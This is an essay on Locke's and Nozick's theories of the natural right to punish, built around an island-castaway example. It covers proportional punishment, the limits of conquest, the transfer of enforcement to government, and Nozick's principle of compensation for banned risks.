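If Martha flogs Hugh for stealing Ruth's canoe, and Ruth then finds that the tide had carried it to the far side of the island, Martha has hurt a man without any right to. Locke does not say what answering for this would involve, but his other rules suggest that Hugh may demand reparation and that Ruth may help him get it. It is less clear whether they may also punish Martha. If she flogged him out of spite, she is an offender like any other. But if she weighed the evidence honestly and reached the wrong conclusion,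 she has not abandoned the rule of reason, and in §8 abandoning it is what makes a person liable to punishment. However, Locke makes no exception for honest mistakes when he says that people are answerable. Perhaps the best reading is that Martha owes Hugh compensation in either case, but that he and Ruth may punish her only if she was malicious or careless.

The larger difficulty is that "the rest of mankind" consists of individuals who judge for themselves and can also be wrong. On the island it means Ruth and Hugh, and if Ruth shares Martha's mistake, or if Martha is stronger than both of them, nobody will hold Martha to account. In §21 Locke accepts that when there is no judge on earth, a person can only decide in his own conscience whether someone has put himself in a state of war with him, and will answer to God for the decision. He calls the resort to force in such cases an appeal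 to heaven. In §176 he says that whoever makes this appeal must be sure that he has right on his side, and that the right is worth the trouble. Martha did not meet this demanding standard if she went only by a missing canoe and Hugh's bad reputation, though she would probably have told Ruth that she was sure.

### What a just victor may not take

The chapter on conquest begins with unjust conquerors, who gain no rights at all. Locke compares them in §176 to a robber who breaks into a house and makes the owner sign away his estate with a dagger at his throat. A conqueror with a just cause gets much more, since he has the power of life and death over those who used unjust force against him. But his power stops there, and Locke expected readers to find this strange because conquerors in practice took whatever they wanted. He protects the following from them:

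- **People who took no part.** The victor has power only over those who "actually assisted, concurred, or consented" (§179). It makes no difference that the others live under the same rulers, because a people cannot authorise its rulers to do an injustice that none of its members had the power to do. If Hugh has a cousin on the island who knew nothing about the theft, Martha may not seize the cousin to make Hugh give himself up.
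- **Children.** A father has no power over his child's life or liberty, so he cannot forfeit them by what he does (§§182, 189). Martha may not make Hugh's son work off his father's penalty.
- **What a family needs to live.** The victor may take the loser's goods to cover his damages and the cost of the war, but the wife's share is hers, and the children have a claim to be fed. If there is not enough for everyone, a victor who has plenty must accept less than he is owed (§183).
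- **Land.** In §184 Locke reckons that a war usually destroys a year or two's crops, and seldom as much as four or five. Where all the land is in use, owning it for ever is worth vastly more than that. Ruth could not claim Hugh's garden for good because he trampled her yams one season.
- **Obedience.** A promise that someone extracts by force, without right, does not bind (§186). If Martha makes Hugh's cousin swear at spearpoint to obey her, he owes her nothing.

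A victor who oversteps these limits "is an aggressor" and puts himself in a state of war with the people he wrongs (§196). They may then resist him as they would any other attacker. Locke is more definite here than in §13 about what it means to be answerable, though holding the victor to account still depends on his victims being strong enough to resist.

Enforcing the law does not give anyone a right to rule either, however long and fairly they have done it. Locke writes in §175 that conquest is as far from setting up a government as demolishing a house is from building a new one.

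### Who counts as an offender

Locke usually describes an offender as someone who has made a choice. In §8 the offender "declares himself to live by another rule" than reason, and in §11 he has renounced reason. A threat to kill must also be deliberate. Under §16, a person puts himself in a state of war by declaring, in word or action, a "sedate settled design" on another's life, but not by a hasty outburst. If Hugh shouts in a quarrel that he will kill Ruth, she may not kill him for it. If she finds him sharpening a stake, and Martha tells her which night he has chosen, she need not wait for him to come.

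The robber in §18 has announced no such design, but Locke counts him as an aggressor because he is using force. A thief who begins without force can also become an aggressor. Under §181, someone who takes a thing quietly or by fraud and then uses force to keep it counts as having used force from the start. Hugh took the canoe while Ruth slept, but he becomes an aggressor when he stands over it with a club.

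A person can be as dangerous by mistake as by intent. Ruth lights a fire on a dry day to clear scrub for a yam garden, convinced that the wind will carry it out to sea. Martha, whose hut is nearby, is convinced that the wind will blow inland. Both women accept that nobody may burn a neighbour's home, and they disagree only about the wind.

Locke does not clearly cover a case like Ruth's, in which her mistake about the weather lets a fire burn Martha's hut. In §6 he forbids people to impair what preserves another's life, and he does not mention intention, so perhaps Ruth is breaking the law of nature. But she has not renounced reason or declared anything. In §12 Locke says that the law of nature is at least as plain to a rational person as the laws of a country, which would count against Ruth if she were mistaken about the law, but her mistake is about the weather. In §10 he connects reparation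 with damage that comes from a transgression, so it is uncertain whether Ruth would owe Martha a new hut. If she sees the wind turn and lights the fire anyway, the case is clear, because she has chosen to put Martha in danger.

Martha could presumably put out the fire or take the torch from Ruth's hand, because protecting others in this way does not depend on Ruth's guilt. Locke says in §11 that people may do "all reasonable things" to preserve mankind, but he does not say how much force Martha may use against a well-meaning person who resists. There must be some limit. Tunick (2014), in *John Locke and the right to bear arms*, argues that even in the state of nature nobody may kill every stranger who might conceivably become a threat, because §6 requires people to preserve others when their own preservation is not at stake. Ruth with her torch is more dangerous than a stranger who has done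 nothing, but less blameworthy than Hugh with his stake. Nozick tried to work out what people may do about such risks.

### How severe restraint may be

In §11 Locke says plainly that anyone may kill a murderer. It is harder to tell whether he thought people may kill for much lesser crimes. Calvert's *Locke on Punishment and the Death Penalty* (1993) tries to correct the impression that Locke strongly supported capital punishment for a wide range of offences. In *Locke on the Death Penalty*, Simmons granted that Calvert had largely achieved this worthy aim, but he thought the article also encouraged serious misunderstandings of Locke's position.

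Locke looks most severe in §§155, 181, 227 and 232, where he claims that any use of force without right begins a state of war, which apparently allows the victim to kill the aggressor. Simmons attributes these claims to "rhetorical zeal" for political purposes. He says they contradict Locke's considered view in §12, that lesser wrongs call for lesser punishments, and cites Calvert in support.

Between fellow citizens, Locke's passages about war are consistent with §12, because they concern defence and §12 concerns punishment afterwards. Ruth may kill Hugh while he is swinging his club, but once the fight is over she may only punish him in proportion. Where there is no judge, however, §20 lets the victim destroy the aggressor "whenever he can" until he offers peace and makes amends. So if Hugh pushed Ruth over to get the canoe, she could kill him in his sleep a week later, although he would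 have faced only ten days of work for stealing it quietly. The rule is less harsh than it sounds, because Hugh can escape death by offering to return the canoe and to leave her alone in future. But death is still far more than it would normally take to stop a man who pushes people over. Simmons's explanation is plausible, since three of his four passages deal with rulers who use force on their own people, and Locke wanted to show that the people may resist.

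Calvert and Simmons seem to differ more about where the right to kill comes from. In passages that Suess quotes, Calvert traces the state's right to punish to the right of individuals to defend themselves against people who break the law of nature, and Simmons traces any duty to punish to a wider duty to preserve mankind, in oneself and in others. The difference matters if, say, Hugh has killed a fourth castaway and the others have tied him up. Self-defence gives them little reason to kill him unless he is likely to get free. The duty to preserve mankind may give them another reason, since his death might deter other killers. But Hugh is part of mankind too, so they would have to believe that nothing milder would protect the innocent.

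How severe a punishment may be also depends on how much the offender forfeits. In §23 Locke says that someone who has forfeited his life may be made a slave, and that if he finds slavery worse than death, he can resist his master and "draw on himself the death he desires". Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2024* (2024) notes that the US Constitution still allows involuntary servitude as a punishment for crime. It also says that Locke sometimes seems to claim that criminals lose all their rights, but doubts that he means it. According to Pomona College's *Waldron on Locke*, the philosopher Jeremy Waldron similarly thinks that much of what Locke says about the treatment of criminals makes sense only if they keep some of their rights. Waldron must be right about §8, because if Hugh had no rights left, it could not be wrong to use arbitrary power over him.

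The argument for slavery in §23 is also weak on Locke's own terms. He reasons that a master who may kill a captive does him no injury by making him work instead. But in §182 he denies that the right to kill a highway robber includes the right to take his money, even though taking it "seems less", so it is not obvious that a right to kill includes a right to enslave. In §183 Locke lets the victor use the loser's service only as reparation, so that service would end once the loser had worked off the damage.

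Calvert thinks the right to kill is built into Locke's theory of government. He argues, crediting his colleague Karen Wendling, that a Lockean state might never execute anyone but could not decide that it had no right to. The power that people give up when they form a state includes killing aggressors in appropriate circumstances, such as self-defence. This shows that the state may kill some attackers, but not that it may execute a prisoner, because §8 still requires each penalty to be necessary for restraint. Three castaways may have no safe way to hold a murderer, but a country with secure prisons usually does. By Locke's own measure, such a country would have to show that executing murderers saves lives that imprisoning them would not.

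## How the right passes to government, and when it comes back

The limits on private punishment work only if the people who punish respect them, and Locke did not expect that they would. In §13 he anticipates the objection that it is unreasonable to let people judge their own cases, because self-love makes them favour themselves and their friends, and ill nature and revenge make them punish too harshly. He grants this, adding that a man unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly be just enough to condemn himself for it. He still held that people have a natural right to punish, but he concluded that they have a strong reason to hand it over to a government.

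### What a state of nature lacks

According to §§124–126, people in a state of nature lack a settled law, an impartial judge and the power to carry out a just sentence.

People without a government lack a settled law, even though the law of nature binds them. Locke explains in §136 that this law is unwritten and exists only in people's minds, so it is hard to convince someone who misapplies it out of passion or interest that he is mistaken. If Hugh insists that anyone may take a canoe left out overnight, Ruth has no statute to show him.

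Without an impartial judge, people go too far in punishing wrongs against themselves and, Locke adds in §125, neglect wrongs against others. This is awkward for a doctrine that gives everyone the right to punish. Martha is more likely than Ruth to be fair to Hugh, but less likely to take the trouble to punish him.

As for power, people who commit an injustice will usually defend it by force if they can, which makes punishing them dangerous (§126). Locke had argued that somebody must have a right to enforce the law of nature because it would otherwise be in vain, but here he admits that the law often goes unenforced.

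Curing one defect does little good while the others remain. If the castaways wrote their rules on a board, they would still quarrel about whether Hugh had broken them, and if they appointed a judge, Hugh could ignore her. Adding power without law would be worse than adding nothing, since Locke says in §137 that a person is much worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than under that of 100,000 separate men. So he requires a government to supply all three remedies. It must rule by standing laws that people know, decide disputes through upright judges, and use force at home only to carry out those laws (§131).

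### The two powers that members give up

Suppose a ship brings thirty more castaways, and everyone except Hugh agrees to form a commonwealth with an elected assembly, a judge and two constables. Hugh stays on his own across the bay. According to Locke (§§128–130), each of the others had two natural powers and gives up the two on different terms.

One is the power to do whatever they think fit, within the law of nature, to preserve themselves and others. They give up only part of this power, by letting the society's laws regulate it as far as its members' preservation requires. This helps explain how a government can make new rules, which nobody in a state of nature could do. Martha had no power to order everyone to keep their canoes on the north beach. But each castaway could decide how to protect himself and his belongings, and once they let the assembly regulate those decisions, it may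 order all canoes to be kept there. Locke accepts in §129 that these laws take away some of the liberty the law of nature allowed.

The other is the power to punish, which they give up "wholly". They also promise to use their own strength to help the government carry out its sentences. If a member called Giles steals Ruth's fishing net, neither she nor Martha may punish him. Ruth has to take her complaint to the judge, and if the constables call on Martha to help catch Giles, she must go. Locke says in §88 that the commonwealth's judgments are really each member's own, since he or his representative made them. That is hard to believe when the majority has outvoted him. Locke's argument in §97 is better: if decisions bound only the members who agreed with them, everyone would be as free as before, and the agreement to form a society would have meant nothing.

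As a result, he writes in §87, the members exclude all private judgment and the community becomes the umpire between them. Ruth may still believe that Giles is guilty, but she may no longer act as his judge, even when she is right. If she alone saw him take the net, and the judge acquits him for lack of other evidence, she has to put up with it.

The commonwealth might instead have let its members go on punishing under supervision, for instance by publishing a list of penalties and allowing Ruth to impose the listed one on Giles. Tunick suggests two reasons why Locke wanted to end private punishment altogether, though he grants that Locke never states them. A private penalty might fail to express the judgment of the whole public, and without coordination nobody could be sure that an offender had suffered the right amount. The second reason is stronger here, because the castaways had this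 problem before they had a government, when Martha wanted ten days of work from Hugh and Ruth wanted twenty.

Tunick reads §119 to mean that everyone living within a commonwealth's jurisdiction, visitors as well as members, gives up the power to judge and punish, so a sailor who lodges in the village for a month may not flog Giles either. On his reading, only those who expressly consent become members and have a part in setting up the commonwealth's constitution.

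A member who "wholly" gives up the power keeps back no class of offences to punish for himself, but he gives it up on the understanding that he will have a judge to go to. In §87 members resign their power in all cases that do not shut them out from appealing to the law. In §88 they give up judgment wherever they can appeal to the magistrate, and in §171 wherever the society can protect them. Locke relies on this condition when he explains what people may do if the judge is absent or corrupt.

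### The federative power

The commonwealth also has to deal with Hugh, who never joined it. Locke calls its power to do so the federative power, which covers war, peace, alliances and every other transaction with people outside the society (§146). The members remain separate persons in relation to one another, but in relation to the rest of mankind they "make one body", which is in a state of nature with all outsiders (§145). Locke calls the federative power natural because it corresponds to one that every individual had before joining.

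Under §145, the public therefore manages any dispute between a member and an outsider, and an injury to one member obliges the whole society to seek reparation. Suppose Hugh paddles over and takes another of Ruth's canoes. No judge has authority over both of them, so she is still in a state of nature with him, but she may not cross the bay and punish him because that right now belongs to the commonwealth. The commonwealth may demand the canoe, punish Hugh, make a treaty with him or decide that the matter is not worth a fight.

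Locke never says outright that a citizen has no private right to punish foreigners, but it follows from §145 and §130, where members give up the power of punishing entirely. There is also a good practical reason for this rule. If Ruth burned down Hugh's hut, he might take revenge on any member of the commonwealth he could catch, and it would be at war without having decided to fight. In §148 Locke warns that putting the society's force under different commands would be likely to cause "disorder and ruin". He is writing about officials, but if every citizen could punish foreigners, each would be a separate command.

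Locke's example of the Swiss and the Indian in the woods of America is compatible with this. He says in §14 that the two are "perfectly" in a state of nature with each other, although the Swiss presumably belongs to a commonwealth. They are in a state of nature because they have no common judge, but the Swiss has still resigned his power to punish. If the Indian cheats him, he may ask his own magistrates to take the matter up. One could object that magistrates in Switzerland are no use to him in America, so he has no one to appeal to and his power returns. Locke does not discuss this objection, but §145 makes no exception for distance, and such an exception would have let every merchant abroad set himself up as an enforcer.

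The arrangement is unequal when the outsider, Hugh, belongs to no commonwealth. He has not transferred his right to punish, so if Ruth wrongs him he may still punish her on his own judgment.

It is less clear what happens to Ruth's claim for reparation, which not even a magistrate can cancel under §11. If the public manages her dispute with Hugh, it might make peace by letting him keep the canoe. Locke does not reconcile §11 with §145. Perhaps the fairest solution is to let the commonwealth settle with Hugh but require it to replace Ruth's canoe.

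Within the society, rulers have to follow standing laws. Locke thought this was much less feasible in foreign affairs, where the right decision depends on what outsiders do and on changing plans and interests, so he left most of it to the prudence of those in charge (§147). Poole (2017) argues in *Locke on the Federative* that this makes the federative power a separate legal category, distinct from both the ordinary powers of the executive and its prerogative. Prerogative is Locke's word for the power to act for the public good without the direction of a law, and sometimes against one, as when a ruler pulls down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading (§§159–160). Prerogative allows exceptions to laws that bind the members, whereas the federative power concerns people whom those laws do not bind. In practice the same officials nearly always hold the federative and executive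 powers, and Locke thought it almost impossible to separate the two. Both are subordinate to the legislature (§153).

So the partiality that Locke conceded in §13 remains in foreign affairs, because a commonwealth that decides what Hugh deserves is judging its own case. Its members can at least restrain one another, since Ruth's neighbours may not share her anger. But if they all want Hugh's land, they have no more reason than she had to be fair to him.

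### Whether a state may punish for the sake of strangers

Martha was entitled to punish Hugh even though he had done nothing to her. If a commonwealth may act toward outsiders as each of its members once could, it should be able to punish a foreign ruler for massacring his own subjects, even when none of its citizens are in danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most common interpretation and gives the Second World War as an example. Even if aggression was not yet a crime for which courts could punish individuals, those responsible for the war would have been liable to punishment because they had broken the law of nature.

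Tuckness (2008), in *Punishment, Property, and the Limits of Altruism*, argues that this reading is wrong when the punishment is altruistic, meaning that it serves people who are not members of the state. A state has only the powers that individuals gave it, and they might reasonably refuse to give it this one, because §6 requires people to preserve others only when their own preservation is not at stake. In the state of nature, Martha could decline to go after Hugh if he was armed and likely to kill her. If the commonwealth could order her to fight a tyrant on another island for the sake of his victims, she would have lost that choice. She has good reason to accept such orders when her own society is under attack, since that society protects her too, but less reason when they benefit people who owe her nothing.

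Locke's text supports fairly well the view that governments have a narrower power to punish than individuals had. In §171 he says that the purpose of this power is to preserve all mankind when individuals hold it, but to preserve the members of the society when a magistrate does. In §131 he allows rulers to use force abroad only to prevent or redress foreign injuries and to protect the community from invasion. But §145 describes the community as a single body in the same state of nature that its members were in, which suggests that it has the same powers. §9 also justifies punishing foreigners by a power that every man naturally has over every other. However, the foreigner in §9 has committed his crime within the state's territory, so punishing him normally protects its own people, and the passage does not settle what a state may do about crimes elsewhere.

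But if members give up their power to punish entirely, and the state does not receive the part of it that serves strangers, then nobody in the commonwealth has that part any more. It seems more likely that this part lapses than that each citizen keeps it because he never handed it over. A citizen who punished a foreigner for wronging another foreigner would start a dispute between himself and an outsider, which under §145 is the public's business. In §128, Locke describes mankind as one great natural community, which people would never have divided into smaller ones if some of them had not been corrupt. On Tuckness's reading, one harm of that division is that strangers lose people who might have rescued them.

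The gap may be smaller in practice than in theory. People who might refuse the state this power might also grant it, and nothing in the argument seems to stop a society from asking its members. Sending only volunteers would avoid compelling anyone to risk his life, though other members would still have to pay for the expedition. Many crimes abroad also threaten people at home. A ruler who massacres his subjects may attack his neighbours next, and punishing him would then also protect the state's own citizens. Governments could abuse this last reply, since they can describe almost any foreign crime as a threat.

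Tuckness grants that the argument he finds in Locke is open to serious objections:

- **It equivocates on the word "body".** The trouble is presumably that Locke treats the society as one body when he gives it a person's place in the state of nature, whereas the reason for narrowing its powers is that it consists of many bodies, each of which can die.
- **It puts too much weight on the right of self-preservation.** A duty to preserve others that stops when one's own life is in danger is still a duty when the danger is slight. Many ways of punishing a foreign wrongdoer, such as refusing to trade with him, would not endanger anyone's life.
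- **It would permit almost unlimited appropriation by states.** If a state must look only to its own members' good, it is hard to see what would stop it from taking as much of the world's land as is useful to them, whatever it left for others.

The objection about self-preservation is the strongest. It suggests that people could reasonably refuse to let a state send them to die for strangers, but not that they could refuse every sacrifice for strangers. So it seems to justify only a narrower conclusion: that a state needs its members' agreement before it imposes grave risks on them for the sake of outsiders.

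### What individuals keep under a government

Members keep a right to defend themselves when the law cannot act in time. Locke shows in §207 that this right does not depend on the size of the loss. If a man with a sword demands a traveler's purse on the highway, the traveler may kill him, even if the traveler has less than twelve pence. Suppose instead that the traveler hands a man a hundred pounds to hold while he gets off his horse, and once the traveler has mounted again, the man refuses to return the money and draws his sword to keep it. The traveler may not even hurt this man, because the traveler's life is not in danger if he leaves the man alone, and a court can make the man repay him.

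The right of defence belongs to the power of self-preservation. Members of a society give up part of that power, so the society may regulate how they use it. Tunick argues that a government may restrict weapons by a properly enacted law that serves the public good, but may not deny people the right to defend themselves in some way. This conclusion surprises many of Locke's American admirers, who cite him in support of a natural right to bear arms.

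Locke also lets people treat a corrupt court as if it did not exist. In §20 he says that when judges deny a remedy by "a manifest perverting of justice" to protect some man or party, they make war on the victims, who have no appeal left on earth. An honest mistake does not meet this standard. Ruth must accept the verdict if the judge misreads the evidence in good faith and acquits Giles, but not if the judge is Giles's sister, hides the evidence and lets him go on robbing Ruth. In §208 Locke says that people in this position may defend themselves and recover by force what others have unlawfully taken by force.

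Locke goes further in his reply to William Barclay, a defender of absolute monarchy. Barclay allowed a people to resist an intolerably cruel king but not to punish him, because an inferior cannot punish a superior. Locke answers in §235 that this is true only while the king is their superior. A king who uses unjust force puts himself in a state of war with his people, which cancels his rank, and if they win they may punish him. Locke therefore lets subjects punish a ruler only after he has lost his authority over them by his own act.

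### When a government dissolves

In §211, Locke distinguishes the end of a society from the end of its government. A society, he says, almost always ends through foreign conquest. When conquerors scatter a people, everyone returns to the state he was in before, free to look after himself or join another society. The natural right to punish then presumably returns to each person in full.

A government can dissolve while the society survives. This happens if a ruler puts his own will in place of the laws, stops the legislature from meeting, changes the elections without consent or hands the people over to a foreign power (§§214–217). It also happens if the rulers try to seize the people's property or enslave them (§§221–222). The people are then free to set up a new legislature. They need not wait until the tyranny is complete, because telling them to act only after they are enslaved would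 be "rather mockery than relief" (§220).

But the power goes back to them together, not to each of them separately. Locke ends the *Second Treatise* (§243) by saying that the power individuals gave the society can never revert to them while the society lasts, because otherwise there would be no community. If the island's governor locks up the assembly and rules by decree, Ruth regains a share in the community's right to choose a new assembly, but not a right to punish Giles as she sees fit. If the majority prefers a different constitution from the one she wants, its choice binds her.

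Other passages are harder to fit with this. Locke says in §219 that when nobody executes the laws, the people become "a confused multitude", and in §212 that when a usurper displaces the legislature, each person is free to follow their own will. He does not say who may punish a thief before a new assembly meets. The best answer is probably that members may protect themselves and hold the thief, since there is no magistrate, but should leave his sentence to the community if it can still gather and decide. This is consistent with §243 and still lets people defend themselves against robbery.

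Locke writes that "the people shall be judge" of whether the government has betrayed its trust, because anyone who appoints a trustee may decide whether he has done his job (§240). If a prince and some of his people disagree about an important matter on which the law is silent or doubtful, the body of the people is the proper umpire (§242). If the prince refuses to accept its decision, the only appeal left is to heaven. Locke took the idea from Jephtha, who in the Book of Judges calls on God to judge between Israel and the Ammonites and then leads out his army (§21).

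Private judgment comes back here because Locke holds that people could never have given up this part of it. Nobody may give another person the power to destroy him, so everyone keeps the right to judge whether he has cause to appeal to heaven (§168). Locke gives this liberty to "any single man" as well as to the people as a whole.

Locke answers the objection that this invites constant rebellion by saying that people put up with great mistakes and many bad laws, and rebel only after a long series of abuses that all point the same way (§225). He adds that one man or a few can no more disturb a settled government than a raving madman can (§208). These predictions about how people will behave do not limit what a person has a right to do, and they are reassuring only as long as individuals are weak compared with their society. If a few people had the means to overturn a government, everyone else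 would have to rely on the conscience of those few, and on the warning that they will answer to God if they are wrong (§176).

### Whether a weak government counts as none

Most governments fail to catch most thieves. If people give up their power to enforce the law on condition that they have a judge to go to, one could argue that they regain it whenever the judge is ineffective. Locke gives this argument some support, saying in §219 that laws nobody can execute are no better than no laws, and in §171 that people give up their power only where society can protect them.

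Yet the dissolved government he describes in §219 is an extreme case, in which the administration of justice has ended and no power remains in the community to direct its force. In §176 he considers a man whom a robber has left without the means to go to law, and another who is crippled and cannot leave his house. If they have no way of seeking a remedy, he says, they can only be patient, though a son may take up the case later. He does not suggest that either may hunt down the robber, even though they get no help from the law.

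These passages are consistent if the test is whether a person can take his case to a judge with authority, not whether he is likely to win. A looser test would defeat the purpose of leaving the state of nature, since everyone who lost a case would be tempted to decide the court was too weak to count. So if the island's constables catch only one thief in ten, the commonwealth is still a government, and Ruth may not punish the other nine herself.

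The question is harder when a government works in some places and not in others. Suppose that the constables never cross the river, and Ruth farms on the far side. When Giles raids her yams at night, nobody can come in time, and she may defend herself as anyone may. If she catches him, she can still take him to the judge in the village, and by the test just given she must. But if the river floods and cuts the farms off for months, the farmers have no judge during that time and may have to hold a court of their own.

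A council that never had authority is different from a weak government. Suppose the castaways had never formed a commonwealth, but sometimes asked three elders for advice about their quarrels and followed it when they liked it. However wise the elders were, they would no more be a government than Martha would be if Ruth and Hugh let her decide who owns the canoe. The castaways would never have given anyone the power to govern, so each would still have the natural right to punish. A weak government can recover by hiring more constables, but the elders would first need the others to agree to obey them.

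## Nozick on risk, unreliable enforcers and the rise of a state

Locke thought that people could leave the state of nature only by agreeing to form a commonwealth. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, tried to show that a state could arise without such an agreement, even if nobody intended to set one up. He was answering American anarchists who believed in private property and strong individual rights, and who thought that every state must violate those rights. In their view, if Hugh joins no commonwealth and punishes people who rob him, a government that jails him for it is punishing him for doing what it does itself when it jails a thief. If it taxes Ruth to pay for protecting Giles, it takes her property without her consent. Nozick took these charges seriously, and claimed in his preface that a state would arise by a process that "need not violate anyone's rights".

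Nozick accepted much of what the anarchists assumed. He started from Locke's state of nature and admitted that neither he nor Locke had a full theory of where people's rights come from. He also agreed with Locke that a group has only the rights its members passed on to it. So if a state may coerce people who have not consented, it may do so only to enforce moral rules that individuals could already enforce. His view was still similar in 2001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reports that he wrote that year that society should coercively demand only "adherence to the ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights, meaning rights that others not do certain things to us.

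These assumptions ruled out an easier answer to the anarchists. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had suggested that people who benefit from others' cooperation owe them similar cooperation in return. If so, Hugh might have to obey the commonwealth because he enjoys the peace it keeps. Nozick replied with the example of a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system and assigns each resident one day a year to run the entertainment. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, and now your day has come. He thought you need not give up the day, since your neighbours cannot create an obligation by giving you something you never asked for.

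### From protective associations to one strong agency

If the thirty-three castaways never formed a commonwealth and each went on punishing wrongs privately, feuds would be hard to end. Even if Hugh told Giles he was finished taking revenge, Giles could never be sure that Hugh would not try again when a good chance came.

People would therefore band together for protection. In the simplest association, every member answers every call for help, which is tiring, and a quarrelsome member can drag everyone else into his fights. Nozick expected associations to solve these problems by hiring protectors and investigating complaints before acting. Some would become businesses that sell protection. They would also discourage private revenge by refusing to protect a client from retaliation he provokes.

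Suppose the island has two such firms, Harbour and Hill. Hill finds that Giles, a Harbour client, robbed one of its own clients, and Harbour finds that he didn't. Nozick considers three ways in which conflicts like this could develop:

- **One firm always wins the fights.** The loser's clients get poor protection, so they switch to the winner.
- **Each firm wins near its own base.** Clients who live in the wrong place move or change firms, and a border forms.
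- **The firms are evenly matched.** To avoid constant fighting, they agree to send disputed cases to a third judge and to accept the result.

In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under a single system. Nozick thought protection tends towards monopoly because its value depends on how strong other people's protectors are. Unlike a slightly worse fishing net, which still catches fish, a slightly weaker protector may be no use against a stronger one.

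*The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren 2026) describes the replies of libertarian critics who doubted this. The economist Murray Rothbard thought a dominant agency was possible but unlikely, and that Nozick was guessing what a free market would do. The libertarian writer Roy Childs objected to calling a group of cooperating firms a monopoly, since by that reasoning all the world's farmers together have a monopoly on food. Childs is right that "monopoly" is the wrong word, but if all the firms must obey one appeals court, their clients have little more choice about who finally judges them than citizens of a state do.

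How much Rothbard's doubt matters depends on what Nozick was trying to prove. Warren distinguishes a weak reading, on which a minimal state *could* arise without wronging anyone, from a strong one, on which it *would* do so. The weak claim would refute anarchists who say that a state is always unjust unless everyone under it consents, but it would not justify any existing state. The philosopher Ralf Bader defends the strong reading, arguing that correcting past injustice means having the institutions that would have existed if nobody had violated anyone's rights. That makes the imaginary history relevant to real states, but it also requires Nozick to know how history would have gone if everyone had acted justly, and Rothbard has good reason to doubt that anyone knows this.

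Even if Harbour comes to dominate the island, it still isn't a state, because it protects only people who pay, and because a few people, whom Nozick calls independents, have joined no firm and punish on their own judgment. Hugh, an independent, is sure that Ruth, a Harbour client, cut his nets, and he is on his way to flog her. Harbour could wait and make him pay compensation if he turns out to be wrong, but by then Ruth might be badly hurt or dead. If Harbour stops him in advance, it may be stopping someone who is in the right. Nozick needed a theory of risk to decide whether Harbour may stop him.

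### When people may forbid a risk

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary around her that others may not cross without her consent. Before considering acts that might cross it, he asks why we forbid acts that certainly would, instead of allowing them as long as the person who crosses compensates the victim enough to leave her no worse off.

One reason not to allow boundary crossings whenever compensation is required is that the person who crosses may escape without paying. Compensation that only makes up the victim's loss also gives him the whole benefit of the exchange. If Ruth would sell her canoe for twenty days' work and Hugh would give forty, they could bargain over the difference, but if he may take the canoe and do twenty days' work, he keeps all of it. Some injuries, such as death, may be impossible to compensate.

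Nozick's most original reason for forbidding assaults, even when the attacker can pay compensation, is the fear they cause. Suppose someone tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would spend the month jumping at noises, even if you thought $2,000 covered the injury. People whose arms he never breaks would be afraid too, and nobody would compensate them. You would not feel the same fear if you knew that someone might take your car and compensate you completely. Nozick concludes that the public has an interest in forbidding assaults.

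Nozick did not want to forbid every act that crosses someone's boundaries without consent, though. People cause accidents, and sometimes nobody can find out beforehand whom an act will affect. Where asking is impossible or very expensive, he was inclined to allow some useful acts that do not cause fear, if the person responsible compensates those affected afterwards. He admitted that he had not found a precise principle for this.

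Risk is harder still, and Nozick found it difficult to imagine a principled way for a natural-rights theory to decide how much to allow. An obvious approach is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability and forbid anything above a fixed limit. But in Locke's tradition, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so the limit would have to be below the value of one pin. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that Martha's hut took her 500 days to build, and Ruth's cooking fire has one chance in 1,000 of burning it down. The expected loss is half a day's work, which is worth far more than a pin, so this test would forbid Ruth to cook.

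Small risks also add up. If thirty people light fires, each fire may be safe enough not to worry Martha, but all thirty together may frighten her. Forbidding all of them would be excessive, but allowing only some would require somebody to choose which ones. Nozick says nobody in a state of nature has a right to make that choice, and people cannot acquire it by forming an association.

Nozick considered three policies towards a risky act. People could forbid it, allow it if the person responsible pays anyone he harms, or allow it if he pays everyone he exposes to the risk. Paying everyone exposed seemed fairest to him, but working out and collecting so many tiny payments would be enormously expensive. The legal philosopher Charles Fried had proposed a cheaper arrangement, in which people let one another impose normal risks because each gains the same freedom. Nozick pointed out that this is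 unfair to a child who dies from someone else's risk before she is old enough to impose any.

### The epileptic driver and the duty to compensate

An epileptic who drives is more likely than other drivers to cause an accident. But he might also drive all his life without hurting anyone, and nobody can tell in advance whether he will. Letting him drive endangers other people, but if we stop him, he alone bears the burden of our ignorance, which is a heavy one in a society that depends on cars.

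Nozick answered that people may forbid him to drive if they compensate him for the disadvantage, an idea some writers on AI have since borrowed. Suppose a car would have cost him $3,000 a year and the taxis he needs cost $5,000. A payment of $2,000 a year would let him travel about as well as everyone else. The duty to pay also discourages needless bans, because people will presumably let him drive if they value the extra safety less than the compensation.

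Nozick called this the principle of compensation, and he did not apply it to everyone who is stopped from doing something dangerous. It protects people whom a ban would leave worse off than is normal, as a driving ban would, since almost everyone drives. You owe nothing to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you. Neighbours who forbid a manufacturer's dangerous process do not owe him his lost profits if he can earn a living in other ways, though perhaps he would deserve compensation if the process were his only way to make a living. What counts as normal is not always clear, and Nozick said he had not worked out the details.

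Nozick argued that people may have a right to stop the epileptic from driving only on condition that they compensate him. This was his reply to the objection that requiring compensation is incoherent, because people owe the epileptic nothing if they have a right to stop him and should leave him alone if they don't. His reply seems reasonable, since rights with conditions are familiar. For example, many people think a sailor in a storm may tie up at a stranger's dock without permission, but must pay for any damage to it.

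It is less obvious why the epileptic may not name his own price for giving up driving, when Ruth may name hers for her canoe. Nozick says that someone who buys a canoe gains something from the seller, whereas someone who pays another person not to endanger her ends up no better off than if that person had never existed. He compares the second payment to paying a blackmailer to keep quiet. The comparison is harsh on the epileptic, who wants to drive and is not threatening anyone, but it explains why Nozick thinks he is owed the cost of his taxis and not a share of what the added safety is worth to others.

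The epileptic is also not an offender in Locke's sense, since he has not renounced reason, so nobody may punish him. Nozick still gives a formula for how much force people may use against someone who poses a danger, even if he is innocent. Let H be the harm he would do and *r* his responsibility for it, from 0 to 1. The punishment he deserves is *r* × H. Whether or not he is to blame, a defender may do him harm up to an amount f(H), which is at least H. If he is to blame, she may do up to *r* × H more, but this extra harm counts towards his punishment.

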